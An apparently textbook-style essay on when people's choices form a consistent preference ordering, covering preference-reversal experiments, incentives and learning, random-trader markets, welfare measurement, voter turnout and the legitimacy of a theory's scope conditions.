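Most people's choices in experiments come close to an ordering, but some people's do not, and the same person may be more consistent on one occasion than on another. The question of when to expect an ordering is similar to one the game theorist Ken Binmore addressed in 1992. His well-known answer, as restated in *Learning To Be Imperfect* (Gale, Binmore and Samuelson, 1995), is that theorists should be cautious about predicting behaviour in a game unless the game is reasonably simple, the incentives are adequate, and the players have enough opportunity to learn by trial and error.

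Binmore was writing about games, in which each person's result depends on what others do. The economist Charles Plott made a similar claim about preferences in 1996. According to his *discovered preference hypothesis*, people have consistent preferences but don't know them fully at first. Their early choices in an unfamiliar setting are impulsive. With practice, feedback and something at stake, their choices become stable and reflect what they want.

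### What each condition is supposed to do

When a problem is simple, people are less likely to make mistakes or to need shortcuts that can produce cycles, such as ignoring small differences. Adequate incentives give them a reason to pay attention. Trial and error lets them learn what the options are like and what results their own rules of choice produce.

Binmore puts most weight on learning. Andreozzi (2022), in *Ken Binmore*, explains that Binmore has little faith in people's ability to reason their way to the best choice but much more in their ability to learn it. Players can learn to do well in a simple game without knowing any game theory, just as a footballer can score from a difficult free kick without knowing Newton's laws.

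This kind of learning works only if mistakes lead to significant losses. Gale and colleagues say that when all three conditions hold, theorists can't ignore experiments that repeatedly refute their theories. They treat the ultimatum game as such a case. In a simplified version that Andreozzi describes, the first player can offer to split €4 equally or demand €3 of it. If the second player rejects the demand, both get nothing. Suppose nine people in ten follow a norm of offering equal splits and rejecting unequal ones.

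- A proposer who demands €3 gets it one time in ten, which is worth 30 cents on average. An equal split would have given him €2, so he soon learns to offer one.
- A responder who rejects unequal offers gives up €1 each time, but she receives such an offer only one time in ten. Her policy costs her 10 cents a game, and she may never learn to change it.

The same reasoning applies to cyclic preferences, which people have little chance to unlearn if they seldom lose money by them.

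### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Researchers have tested these ideas for decades on an inconsistency called *preference reversal*, which involves two bets with about the same average payoff. The P-bet offers a high chance of a modest prize, and the $-bet offers a low chance of a large one. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott used this pair, among others, in 1979.

| Bet | Chance of winning | Prize | Loss otherwise | Average payoff |
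|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-bet | 35 in 36 | $4.00 | $1.00 | $3.86 |
| $-bet | 11 in 36 | $16.00 | $1.50 | $3.85 |

Many people choose the P-bet over the $-bet but set a higher minimum selling price for the $-bet. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported this in 1971. In their first experiment, 173 students chose between bets and later priced them, without playing for money. Of these students, 73% priced the $-bet higher in every pair from which they had chosen the P-bet. The opposite reversal, choosing the $-bet and pricing the P-bet higher, is much less common.

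Grether and Plott suspected that the effect would disappear under proper economic conditions. They paid one group according to its decisions and asked another to answer hypothetically. When subjects in the paid group chose the P-bet, they put a higher price on the $-bet 69.7% of the time, compared with 55.9% in the hypothetical group, so the incentives did not reduce the effect and may have increased it.

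### Why a reversal need not be a cycle

Suppose that a woman chooses the P-bet but prices it at $3.80 and the $-bet at $6. Her answers seem to form a cycle.

1. If her prices are accurate, she is indifferent between the P-bet and $3.80, and between the $-bet and $6.
2. She prefers $6 to $3.80.
3. By transitivity, she should therefore prefer the $-bet to the P-bet.
4. But she chose the P-bet.

The argument depends on the first step. She may have a good ordering of bets and sums of money but be bad at pricing bets. When naming a sum, for instance, she may start from the $16 prize and not come down far enough.

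We can find out by asking her to choose between the $-bet and $5, and between the P-bet and $5. If she takes the $5 both times, her choices fit an ordering with $5 first, the P-bet second and the $-bet last, and her price of $6 was too high. If she takes the $-bet over $5, and $5 over the P-bet, her choices form a cycle. Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman ran a test of this kind in 1990. They attributed only about a tenth of the reversals to intransitive preferences, and most of the rest to people overpricing the $-bet.

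The method of payment can also distort the prices people state. Experimenters often draw a random offer and buy the bet at that price if the offer is at least as high as the seller's stated minimum. Naming the true minimum is then the best policy only for a seller who also obeys the independence axiom for gambles. A seller who breaks that axiom could have an ordering and still have good reason to name a different price.

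A preference reversal is a failure of *procedural invariance*, the requirement that two ways of asking about a preference should get the same answer. This failure is a problem for anyone who uses prices to predict choices, whether or not the underlying preferences are transitive.

### How much noise alone can produce

O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) show in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* that random error alone can produce a lopsided pattern of preference reversals, because choosing and pricing need not be equally error-prone. Researchers had usually taken this pattern as evidence of something more than random error, which they expected to make people contradict themselves about equally often in both directions.

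Suppose everybody truly prefers the $-bet, but mistakenly chooses the P-bet 40% of the time and mistakenly prices it higher only 10% of the time. If the errors are independent, 36% of people (0.4 × 0.9) will choose the P-bet and price the $-bet higher, while only 6% (0.6 × 0.1) will do the opposite. Reversals in the usual direction will be six times as common as the opposite kind, even though nobody's preference has changed.

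Noise of this sort can't explain every combination of choices and prices. A person whose errors are equally likely to fall above or below their true value must either choose the safer bet at least half the time and price it higher at least half the time, or do each at most half the time. O'Donoghue and colleagues extend this condition to groups by adding assumptions about how tastes vary between people. Under the weakest assumptions, stable preferences can produce most combinations. Under the strongest in this series of tests, the group must obey the same rule as the individual, which still allows half of all combinations.

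They then examined 323 earlier experiments, nearly all of them on preference reversal. In 72% of these, people favoured the safer option more often when choosing than when pricing. A conventional test, under which the two shares should be equal, rejects stable preferences in 67% of the experiments. Under the rule just described, 45% fall outside what stable preferences allow, but the departure is statistically significant in only 20%. Under the weakest assumptions, it is significant in 3%.

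A test that allows half of all possible results will miss many real inconsistencies, so these figures don't establish that preferences were stable. A second analysis uses two recent studies that recorded the same people's choices and valuations in 84 groups of related questions. It assumes that tastes and errors are normally distributed, and it rejects stable average preferences in 77% or 82% of the groups, depending on the method.

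However, the familiar direction disappears, since choosing made people look more cautious than pricing in about half the groups and less cautious in the other half. People tended to be more cautious in choosing when they compared a sure sum with a bet that had two possible results, and more cautious in pricing when the bet had three. Some of these rejections may come from the assumption about distributions, since the valuations in the data were visibly lopsided. I would not put much weight on the exact percentages, but the older evidence for a large, one-directional effect now looks weaker than its reputation suggests.

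### What paying people changes

Grether and Plott's result fits a wider pattern. Camerer and Hogarth's *The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments* (1999) reviewed 74 studies that compared unpaid, low-paid and high-paid participants. Pay often improved performance in tasks that reward diligence, such as remembering lists or copying data. In choices between gambles, it usually changed average behaviour little, though it made people somewhat more cautious.

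The results that bear most directly on an ordering are mixed.

| Study | What it measured | Without pay | With pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grether and Plott (1979) | Reversals among choices of the P-bet | 55.9% | 69.7% |
| Bohm (1994) | Reversals between payments at different dates | 29% | 19%, not a significant change |
| Loomes and Taylor (1992) | Cycles among three gambles | 21.6% | 18.5%, not a significant change |
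| Cox and Grether (1996) | Intransitive choices | 16% | 11%, not a significant change |

In a 1953 experiment, Ward Edwards found fewer intransitive choices when people played for real money. But Camerer and Hogarth knew of no replicated study in which people violated a theory of rational choice at low stakes, as a specific psychological theory predicted, and obeyed it at high stakes. Their sample of studies was not random, and they counted results instead of combining them statistically, so they could have missed a modest benefit that small studies were too weak to detect. The three insignificant changes in the table are all in the right direction.

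One explanation is that effort helps only people who have the right skill for the task. In one study, participants predicted which students had won honours, and received a formula that was right 70% of the time. Those paid for accuracy tended to abandon the formula for their own judgement, and did slightly worse than unpaid participants.

Financial incentives reduce the spread of people's answers more reliably than they change the average. In one experiment on pricing, a larger penalty for misstating a value halved the spread without changing the average. We should therefore expect incentives to remove careless slips but to have much less effect on inconsistencies that come from a rule people apply carefully.

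### Exploiting people until they change

Experience can teach people skills that higher pay alone can't. Camerer and Hogarth cite an estimate that one session of practice in an auction improved the fit between bids and theory about as much as multiplying the stakes by ten or twenty. James Cox and Grether combined practice with pay in a study of preference reversal. In repeated auctions where each seller had an incentive to name a true minimum price, the rate of the usual reversals among paid participants fell from about 75% in the first round to below 30% by the fifth. In another type of auction, repetition eliminated the usual pattern only when participants were paid, which suggests that practice and incentives can work better together.

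In 1990, Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu turned each participant's reversals into a money pump. The woman in the example would pay $6 for the $-bet, swap it for the P-bet, which she prefers, and then sell the P-bet for $3.80. She would end up with no bet and $2.20 less than she started with. After a few rounds of these trades, the participants stopped making reversals.

This evidence shows people changing what they do after they meet an exploiter, which the money-pump argument could not show. However, Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and John O'Brien had found in 1985 that exploiting people reduced the size of their reversals but not the number. An experimenter who repeatedly trades against somebody's stated prices also gives unusually clear feedback, which few people get outside a laboratory.

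A participant can escape the money pump by changing either the price or the choice. In 2003 Todd Cherry, Thomas Crocker and Jason Shogren reported that people mostly lowered their price for the risky bet. This could mean that the original price was the mistake, or only that people had learned which answer was costing them money.

### Dealers and collectors

The economist John List looked for the effects of experience in an existing market. At a sports-card show in Florida, he gave 148 people one of two souvenirs of similar value, chosen at random, and then offered to swap it for the other. Whatever their tastes, about half should have received the souvenir they liked less and accepted the swap.

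In an experiment List published in 2003, people at a sports card show were given a souvenir and offered a swap for a different one. Of the 74 professional dealers, 45% accepted, compared with 23% of the 74 ordinary visitors. The visitors seemed to value a souvenir more once they owned it, which economists call the *endowment effect*. Someone who would refuse to swap whichever souvenir they were given does not reveal one strict ranking of the two. Visitors who frequently traded behaved much like the dealers, with 47% accepting the swap, compared with 7% of those who seldom traded. In 2004, List reported a similar difference between dealers and other people with mugs and chocolate bars, so the dealers' experience seemed to carry over to goods they didn't deal in.

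People who are unattached to their possessions may be more likely to become dealers, in which case trading would not have caused the difference. List addressed this in a later experiment by giving some people a reason to trade more, and again found that experience weakened the effect.

The results have another possible explanation. A visitor with no ranking of the souvenirs might sensibly keep the one in her hand, as Clara might stay in her flat if she did not prefer another. Dealers have to price everything they handle, so they must settle comparisons that most people leave open. If so, experience fills gaps in people's preferences instead of correcting mistakes, and Plott's word "discovered" may not fit.

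### Whether markets reveal preferences or make them

Graham Loomes, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden objected in 2003 that repeated markets may make people more consistent because their valuations drift towards the prices they see. If this *shaping* hypothesis is right, the preferences people show in these markets are partly a product of the markets themselves.

Researchers often use second-price auctions to study the gap between what people will pay for something and what they will accept to give it up. The highest bidder buys at the second-highest bid, or the seller with the lowest ask sells at the second-lowest ask. Suppose everybody moves their bid or ask halfway towards the price after one round.

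| | First round | Price | Second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bids from five buyers | £2, £3, **£4**, £6, £9 | £6 | £4, £4.50, **£5**, £6, £7.50 |
| Asks from five sellers | £3, £6, **£8**, £9, £12 | £6 | £4.50, £6, **£7**, £7.50, £9 |

The median bid rises from £4 to £5 and the median ask falls from £8 to £7, so the gap between them halves. The gap narrows because this type of auction sets a price above most of the bids and below most of the asks, not because anyone has learned anything about what they want.

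Shaping could also explain why preference reversals fade. When people sell bets in such an auction, the lowest asks set the price, and the others move down towards it. Asks for the $-bet start higher and vary more, so they fall further, which reduces the overpricing that causes most reversals.

An experimenter can separate the two accounts by changing the pricing rule. If people are discovering their preferences, they should reach the same valuations under any rule that rewards honest answers. If prices shape the valuations, a rule that sets a low price for buyers should lower bids. Jack Knetsch, Fang-Fang Tang and Richard Thaler tried this in 2001 with second-price and ninth-price auctions. Over repeated rounds, the gap between bids and asks closed in the second-price auctions but persisted in the ninth-price auctions, where the price was close to the lowest bid or the highest ask. This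 result is hard to reconcile with the idea that repetition only reveals preferences people already had.

In a second test, two groups would see different price histories for the same bet, and each person would later choose in private between the bet and various sums of money. Bets with known odds are better for this than wine or paintings, since buyers may infer a painting's quality from its price. Lasting differences between the groups would favour shaping. A third test would check whether people who had become consistent about one set of bets were also consistent about new bets whose prices they had not seen.

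Both processes may well operate together. A trader can learn not to overprice long shots and still be influenced by the last sale price. Either process can leave people with stable rankings, so an economist predicting trade in an established market may not need to know which has more effect. But the difference matters a great deal for predicting behaviour in a new market, or for treating the resulting preferences as a measure of what is good for people.

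### From the laboratory to the supermarket

If experience taught people a general skill of choosing well, those who were consistent in one setting should also be consistent in others. Chen, Liu and colleagues tested this in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025) with customers of a supermarket chain in southern China. They had two years of purchase records for 1,055 people, each of whom also divided tokens between two risky accounts in 22 rounds of an experiment. They treated each month's supermarket purchases of meat and vegetables as one choice from a budget.

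People whose investments fitted an ordering well were no more likely than others to buy food consistently. The two scores were uncorrelated on the CCEI and on three other measures of consistency.

The difference between risk and food was only part of the reason. Another 302 customers did three experimental tasks, in which they divided money between risky accounts, divided money between themselves and someone else, and chose food. Their scores were moderately correlated across the tasks. But within the supermarket, correlations between food categories and between periods were generally low.

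Those low correlations make the main result harder to interpret. If a person's supermarket score barely predicts their score there a year later, it may be too unstable to correlate with anything. Chen and colleagues found that supermarket choices were more random than experimental ones, and varied with the season, the time of day and discounts. A household that buys more meat in the month of a festival may have the same preferences as before. The correlations within the supermarket improved when the analysis assumed more about the form of people's preferences, which also suggests that the basic scores contain a lot of noise.

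Still, consistency in the experiment depended on cognitive ability, the use of simple rules, and learning from one round to the next, while in the supermarket it depended partly on shopping experience. The study therefore doesn't support the idea that rationality is a single trait people carry from one setting to another. Experimental auctions also suggest that people learn something narrower than a general skill. In one that Camerer and Hogarth describe, groups of three bidders gradually learned to avoid overpaying for an object of uncertain value. When the groups grew to six, the bidders should have become more cautious, because the winner was more likely to have overestimated the value, but they raised their bids.

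### Tests on language models

Researchers now put similar questions to language models. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested several families of models, including the small model Qwen3-4B, for completeness, transitivity and two other axioms of expected utility theory. Some prompts specified a clear goal, while others gave looser guidance that the model had to interpret. Models that wrote out their reasoning before answering satisfied the axioms more often than models that didn't, and prompts that induced an emotion lowered the scores modestly. The overall score combines all four axioms, so it doesn't show how close the models' choices came to an ordering.

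### How the conditions compare

The table sets Binmore's conditions beside two others that the experiments suggest, direct exploitation and familiarity with the setting.

| Condition | Why it should help | Evidence | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A simple problem | Fewer slips and less need for shortcuts | Asking for direct choices instead of prices removes most apparent cycles in preference reversal | Reversals occur with only two bets, and O'Donoghue and colleagues estimate that choices are noisier than valuations |
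| Adequate incentives | People pay attention | Answers often vary less, according to Camerer and Hogarth | Pay did not reduce reversals in Grether and Plott's experiment, and extra effort can hurt |
| Trial-and-error learning | People find out what they want and what their rules lead to | Reversals faded in Cox and Grether's repeated auctions, and List's dealers showed little endowment effect | Prices may shape valuations, and people may never correct a cheap mistake |
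| Exploitation | Each inconsistency costs money at once | Reversals stopped after a few rounds in Chu and Chu's experiment | Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien found smaller reversals but no fewer of them |
| A familiar setting | People can reuse what they have learned | Scores on similar experimental tasks were moderately correlated in the study by Chen and colleagues | Consistency in the experiment did not predict consistency in the supermarket |

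## What a theory of limited scope can and cannot answer

People who choose consistently in one setting may not do so in another, so a theory that assumes ordered preferences will fit some situations better than others. How much a poor fit matters depends on the question. An economist can predict that sales will fall when a price rises even if the buyers have no preferences at all, but without ordered preferences it is much harder to say whether those buyers are better off afterwards.

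### Buyers who choose at random

Gary Becker made the point about sales in "Irrational Behavior and Economic Theory" (1962). His buyer divides an income between two goods by picking a point on the budget line at random, with every point equally likely. Peck (2006) writes the quantity bought as αI/p, where I is income, p is the price and α is the share of income spent on the good. In Becker's case α averages one half.

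Suppose the buyer has an income of 12. At a price of 1 she buys anything from 0 to 12 units, and 6 on average. At a price of 2 she can afford at most 6 units, and she buys 3 on average. Demand falls because the higher price leaves her less to choose from.

An individual buyer can still buy more at the higher price. This happens if the share she picks the second time is more than double the first, which has a one in four chance. Among 100 such buyers, though, average demand is almost certain to fall.

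Part of the fall occurs because the price rise makes buyers poorer, but demand falls even if we compensate them for that. If the other good also costs 1, the average basket before the price rise contains 6 units of each good. That basket costs 18 after the rise, so we give every buyer an income of 18. They then buy an average of 4.5 units of the dearer good and 9 of the other. Peck (2018) points out that, with two goods and many buyers, average purchases satisfy WARP even though many individuals behave irrationally. An economist who saw only the total purchases could mistake them for those of a single consumer with ordered preferences.

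Complete and transitive preferences don't guarantee that demand for a good falls when its price rises. A poor household with such preferences may live on bread and a little meat. If bread becomes more expensive, the household may have to give up the meat and buy more bread instead.

We can answer few other questions with Becker's model. It implies that buyers spend half their income on each good whatever the prices, so doubling a price halves the quantity sold, whether the good is insulin or ice cream. To predict how much a tax will raise, a government needs to know something about what people want. Becker wrote that "households may be irrational and yet markets quite rational", but Sundstrom (2014) warns against reading this as a claim that markets allocate goods efficiently. If half the buyers like only tea and half like only coffee, but all choose at random, most could gain by swapping.

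### Random traders in an auction

The economist Israel Kirzner objected that Becker had not eliminated rationality, because Becker's consumers take prices as given (recounted in Langlois, 2009, *Irrational Behavior and Rational Addiction*). In 1993 Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder published simulations in which traders who bid at random set the prices themselves.

Sunder (2023) explains in *The importance of structural rationality* that the idea came from a course on computerised trading. His students had written trading programs and wanted to compete against one by their teachers, so Gode and Sunder wrote a single line of code. Each seller asks a random price between the item's cost and $200, and each buyer bids a random price between zero and what the item is worth to them. A trade takes place when a bid and an ask meet. The program has no memory and does not learn, and its only restriction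 is that it never proposes a price at which it would lose money.

Twelve copies of this program achieved about 99% of the possible gains from trade, virtually the same as the students trading in person. Gode and Sunder spent months looking for a bug that would explain the result. *Zero intelligence in economics and finance* (Ladley, 2012) reports that random traders who were free to make losses achieved about 90% or less.

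Avoiding losses is not enough to produce this efficiency. *Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?* (Tubaro, 2009) gives an example in which five buyers and five sellers can trade in either of these ways.

| Value to the buyer | Seller's cost, first pairing | Gain | Seller's cost, second pairing | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 8 | 7 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 6 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
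| 4 | 3 | 1 | No trade | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | No trade | 0 |
| Total | | 5 | | 15 |

Nobody loses under either pairing, but the first achieves only a third of the possible gains. The second is more likely because the auction gives priority to the highest bid and the lowest ask. A buyer who values the item at 10 bids 5 on average, while one who values it at 2 bids 1, so the buyer with the higher value is much more likely to trade.

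Gode and Sunder described the rule against losses as a budget constraint that the market imposes. Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, reply that no market could impose it. If a buyer values an item at 10 and has 50 to spend, the organisers can stop her bidding 60, but they don't know that she would lose by bidding 20. She has to avoid that bid herself. This criticism seems right, but to avoid the bid she only needs to tell whether a trade at a given price would be worse for her than no trade. She doesn't have to rank the acceptable trades against each other or look for the best one.

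Prices are less predictable than the total gains. Gjerstad and Shachat found that trade prices within a trading period had a typical standard deviation of 8.53 for the random traders and 1.70 for people. The random traders' prices tend to approach the theoretical price late in each period, when those with the most to gain have already traded, but they scatter again when the next period starts. Traders with a simple rule for learning from past bids had a standard deviation of 1.74. *Adaptive-Aggressive Traders Don't Dominate* (2019) describes Cliff's 1997 finding that random traders' prices may not converge on the theoretical price at all when the supply or demand curve is flat.

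According to *Parameterised-Response Zero-Intelligence Traders* (2021), the random traders also did worse than people on profit dispersion, which measures how far each trader's profit is from what theory predicts. Ladley adds that efficiency drops when such traders take part in several linked markets. In a simple auction, then, an economist can predict the total gains by assuming very little about the traders, but needs to assume more to predict the price or each trader's profit.

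### Equilibrium without a ranking

Blume and Easley remark that general equilibrium theory does not require ordered preferences. The best-known result behind this remark is Andreu Mas-Colell's 1974 proof that prices can balance supply and demand in every market at once even if consumers' preferences are incomplete and cyclic.

At any prices, each consumer needs an unbeaten basket among those they can afford. Bela can't find one among flats A, B and C because flats can't be divided. Mas-Colell's consumers can buy goods in any quantity, and their preferences are *convex*, meaning that if they prefer each of two baskets to a third, they also prefer any blend of the two to the third. Convexity and continuity together ensure that an unbeaten basket exists.

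Suppose Gita prefers apple juice to pear, pear to plum, and plum to apple. She compares two blended drinks by imagining one drop taken at random from each, and prefers the drink whose drop she is more likely to like better. If one drink is an equal blend of all three juices, then whatever the other drink contains, she is equally likely to prefer its drop, prefer the drop from the equal blend, or find that both drops are the same juice. She therefore does not strictly prefer any other drink to the equal blend, even though her preferences among the pure juices form a cycle.

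One familiar conclusion about efficiency also still holds. Once people have traded a fixed stock of goods at equilibrium prices, no other way of sharing out the same goods would give everyone a basket they strictly prefer. If one did, each person must have been unable to afford their preferred basket, so these baskets would together cost more than everyone's combined income. But they contain the same goods as before, whose total value equals that combined income, so this is impossible.

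The theorem doesn't explain how a market reaches equilibrium prices. When consumers have gaps in their preferences, each may also have several unbeaten baskets available at the same prices, so we can know that an equilibrium exists and still have little idea what anyone will buy.

### Who is better off

Bela's round trip from flat B to A, then to C and back to B, counts as three improvements "by his own lights". If he would pay £20 for each move, an analyst who added up these sums would find £60 of benefit and no change of flat. A utility function makes this impossible, because the gains around any loop cancel out:

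[u(A) − u(B)] + [u(C) − u(A)] + [u(B) − u(C)] = 0.

In 2009, Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a way to rank some options even when a person's choices are inconsistent. They count x as clearly better than y if the person never chooses y when x is available. This relation can't form a cycle. If it did, a person offered a menu of all the options in the cycle would have to choose one when a clearly better one was available, which the definition rules out.

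Suppose Bela compares two flats by his usual rule but takes the cheapest whenever there are three or more. He then never takes B when A is available, or C when B is available. He takes C over A when only those two are available, but A over C when B is available too. By Bernheim and Rangel's standard, A is clearly better for him than B, and B than C, but the standard does not rank A against C. The standard is a sensible minimum, though it treats all his choices as equally good evidence of his interests. If he takes the cheapest only as a shortcut when he is tired, an analyst might reasonably ignore those choices, but the remaining choices form a cycle.

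Gaps in a person's preferences are a less serious problem, because an analyst can still answer some questions about what would make her better off. Dora, who values an hour of free time at between £10 and £20, is better off if her pay as a lawyer rises. If she left law to play the clarinet, her gain would be between −£100 and £200 a week, so an analyst can't tell whether the move would help her. If further questions narrowed the value of her time to between £14 and £20 an hour, the gain would be between £20 and £200 a week, and the analyst could recommend the move without knowing exactly how she values her time.

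### Why people vote, and what changes turnout

Voting is a well-known failure of rational choice theory, and it shows how a theory can explain a decision badly and still predict something about it. Following the economist Anthony Downs, the political scientists William Riker and Peter Ordeshook proposed in 1968 that a citizen votes if

PB + D > C.

P is the chance that one vote decides the election, B is what the citizen gains if their preferred side wins, and C is the cost of voting. D is any satisfaction from voting itself, such as the feeling of having done one's duty.

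Suppose a citizen gets no satisfaction from doing her duty by voting. If she would gain £1,000 from the right result and has a one-in-a-million chance of deciding it, voting is worth a tenth of a penny to her, so she should stay at home if it takes even a few minutes. The theory doesn't predict zero turnout, because if everyone else stayed at home, her vote would decide the election. But Thomas Palfrey and Howard Rosenthal showed in 1985 that, in a large electorate where people are uncertain how much of a burden voting is for others, almost the only people who vote are those for whom it is almost no burden. This doesn't match real national elections, in which tens of millions of people queue to vote.

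Adding D, the sense of duty, makes the theory fit because we can assume that anyone who votes has a large enough D. Nearly all of the explanation then depends on D, which the theory doesn't explain. This illustrates Hodgson's complaint that the results of utility theory come from assumptions added to it.

The model of voting fails because it assumes that people vote in order to change the result. The failure has little to do with how their preferences are ordered. A citizen who chooses between voting and staying at home has only two options, which can't form a cycle of strict preference, and someone who votes from duty may have complete and transitive preferences.

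The theory is more useful for predicting changes. Suppose D is spread evenly across the population between £0 and £10, and voting costs £4. About 60% of people then vote, falling to about 50% if the cost rises to £5. A different distribution of D could change the size of the fall but not its direction. Anyone who prefers staying at home to voting at £4 also prefers voting at £4 to voting at £5, so by transitivity they prefer staying at home to voting at £5. A person with no ranking of voting and staying at home might do either at each cost, so the prediction is more reliable for a whole electorate than for one citizen.

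Henry Brady and John McNulty tested this prediction using Los Angeles County's reduction in the number of polling places for California's 2003 recall election. Turnout at polling places fell by 3.03 percentage points, while postal voting rose by 1.18 points, so total turnout fell by 1.85 points. We would also expect some people to switch to postal votes if they respond to the effort that voting takes.

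The effect of closeness is harder for the theory to explain. The theory predicts higher turnout in a close election, because P is larger, and turnout often is higher. But in the example, doubling P to two in a million would raise turnout by only a hundredth of a percentage point, or about 100 voters in an electorate of a million. If turnout rises by several points in close elections, something else must be responsible. Parties may campaign harder, or newspapers may pay more attention.

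Field experiments can separate these explanations by changing what people believe without changing the campaign. Alan Gerber and colleagues showed American voters different polls before elections for governor. The polls changed voters' beliefs about how close the race was but had little or no effect on whether they voted. However, Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found that closer polls did raise turnout in Swiss referendums, perhaps because the polls changed the tone of local news as well as people's beliefs. The theory correctly predicts that close races tend to have higher turnout, but a campaigner can't rely on it to show that just telling people a race is close will raise turnout.

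Larry Samuelson's *Economic Theory and Experimental Economics* (2004) discusses judging a theory by whether behaviour responds to changes as the theory predicts, instead of by its exact predictions. In bargaining experiments, people have responded as predicted to a change in their alternatives to a deal, but Jack Ochs and Alvin Roth found that they did not respond as predicted to a change in the cost of delay. Samuelson finds that failure particularly troubling because impatience is central to the theory of bargaining.

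### Whether the assumptions have to be true

The economist Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that we should judge a theory by its predictions and not by the realism of its assumptions. We can predict an expert billiards player's shots by assuming he knows the relevant mathematics, even though he doesn't know it. In the same way, economists can predict what firms will do by treating them as if they maximised profits. On this view, finding that people lack a preference ordering is no objection to a theory that predicts well.

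Becker's random buyer exposes a weakness in this defence. Becker said, in a passage that Fresh Economic Thinking reproduces, that the main evidence for treating households as if they were rational equally justifies treating them as if they were irrational. If we have checked only that demand falls as price rises, we have no basis for choosing between the two models, even though they disagree about nearly everything else. Moscati and Tubaro (2011), in *Becker random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory*, conclude that the "as if" defence is weak in several senses and has badly influenced the design of experiments.

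Hausman replied to Friedman with the example of a used car. A buyer cares only about how the car will perform on the road, but would be foolish not to look at the engine, because a short test drive doesn't show how the car will perform on other roads. Checking a theory's assumptions is useful for the same reason. We can see from its past predictions how well it has worked in the situations we have tried, and its assumptions help us judge whether it will work in a new one. For example, if close elections have high turnout because parties campaign harder in them, turnout won't rise with closeness where parties can't campaign.

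Under Hausman's argument, we need to check only the assumptions on which a prediction depends. This answers a possible objection from defenders of Friedman, who can rightly say that every model contains false assumptions and that checking all of them would leave us with no models. For example, we need to test whether buyers' preferences are transitive if we use a demand curve to say that a price rise leaves them worse off, but not if we only want to know whether sales will fall.

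Friedman himself thought that a theory should specify where it works. In his example, the formula for a body falling in a vacuum predicts very well how a heavy ball falls from a roof, but very badly how a feather does. He concluded that people who use the formula need to know when they can ignore air resistance, not that the formula is false.

### Where the environment does most of the work

In 1994 the philosopher Debra Satz and the political scientist John Ferejohn argued that rational choice theory is most successful when the environment severely constrains what people can do. Its explanations then depend more on the structure of the situation than on anyone's psychology. This would explain why the theory of the firm has done better than the theory of the consumer. A firm that ignores profit in a competitive market goes bankrupt, whoever runs it, but a consumer who chooses badly faces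 no similar penalty. Likewise, a party that ignores votes loses office, but a citizen loses little by voting for no good reason.

Becker's buyers and Gode and Sunder's traders fit this account well. Their budgets and the rules of the auction produce most of the result, and their reasoning contributes almost nothing. But these cases also suggest the objection that the more the environment explains, the less we should credit the assumption of ordered preferences. If firms have only one way to survive, any firm we observe will be using it, and we learn nothing about how it would choose between two.

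We also can't assume that competition favours choosers with ordered preferences. The foraging animal in the two-day example survives best if its choices among A, B and C form a cycle, so natural selection, about as severe a constraint as there is, would favour animals that violate transitivity over those options. Satz and Ferejohn's account therefore works best when we know what the environment rewards and have checked that the rewarded choices fit the ordering in our model.

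Veit (2024) argues in *Rationality and Intransitivity* that economists and philosophers have wasted effort looking for the one true theory of rationality. Biologists call behaviour rational when it maximises fitness, economists when it is consistent, and psychologists when it comes from good reasoning. He thinks these are different things that need different models. On this view, transitivity is an idealisation that is useful for some purposes and misleading for others. In 1991 the mathematician Peter Fishburn, who studied preferences, expected that a general model covering all reasonable patterns of preference would probably prevail. Veit observes that none has, and he regards the resulting variety of models as a success.

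Much of this is persuasive, and the examples of demand, auctions and welfare support it. But a researcher with many models can pick whichever fits after seeing the data. Veit says we cannot know a priori whether an idealisation such as transitivity will be a good one. He is right if "a priori" means without any evidence, but researchers usually have evidence from similar cases. If they can't use it to say in advance which model they expect to work, having several models gives them more ways to avoid being wrong but doesn't improve their predictions.

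### The charge of arbitrary restriction

The political scientists Donald Green and Ian Shapiro made a similar complaint about their own field in *Pathologies of Rational Choice Theory* (1994), arguing that political scientists had learned much less about politics from rational choice theory than its reputation suggested. They criticised, among other habits, "arbitrary domain restriction", in which defenders respond to a failure by declaring that the theory was never meant for that kind of case. Voter turnout was one of their main examples. If researchers exclude every case where the theory fails, no observation can count against it, and it has no empirical content.

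Morris Fiorina, another political scientist, replied that scientists normally expect a theory to work better in some areas than in others. He thought that rational choice models were most useful when the stakes were high and few people were involved, because maximising isn't worth the trouble if the consequences are trivial or your actions make no difference. If so, the theory should do better with legislators than with voters. John Aldrich had argued in 1993 that voting is a poor test of the theory because it takes little effort and brings little benefit, so small influences can tip the decision. Bernard Grofman recommended using the theory to predict changes in turnout instead of its level.

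These are reasonable replies, but Green and Shapiro can still ask why defenders offered them only after decades of trying to explain turnout. The prediction that turnout falls as voting gets harder is also weaker evidence than it looks, because almost anybody would make it without a theory. The shift from polling places to postal votes is better evidence, and a correct estimate of its size would be better still.

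"High stakes" also needs a clear meaning. Fiorina's reason requires it to mean that a person's own choice makes a large difference to that person. If it meant high stakes for the country, the theory ought to explain voting in national elections. Even in Fiorina's sense, we can't assume that high stakes are enough, because Grether and Plott found no reduction in preference reversals in the laboratory when they paid people for their decisions.

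### Testing a scope condition

A *scope condition* specifies the circumstances in which a theory is meant to hold. We can work out what makes one legitimate by considering how a defender of the theory could misuse such a condition.

The scope condition must be stated before the test, because otherwise a defender of the theory could wait for a failure and then exclude that case. We must also be able to tell whether a case falls within the scope without looking at the outcome. Otherwise, a defender could announce in advance that the theory applies only to people with consistent preferences, and then decide who they are by checking whether their choices fit the theory. Finally, there must be a reason to expect the theory to fail outside its scope. Without one, a defender could pick a feature, such as the day of the week, that happened to separate past successes from past failures.

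| Proposed condition | Stated in advance | Identifiable without the outcome | A reason for failure outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| The falling-body formula holds when air resistance is small | Yes | Yes, from the object's weight and shape | Yes, the air slows light objects |
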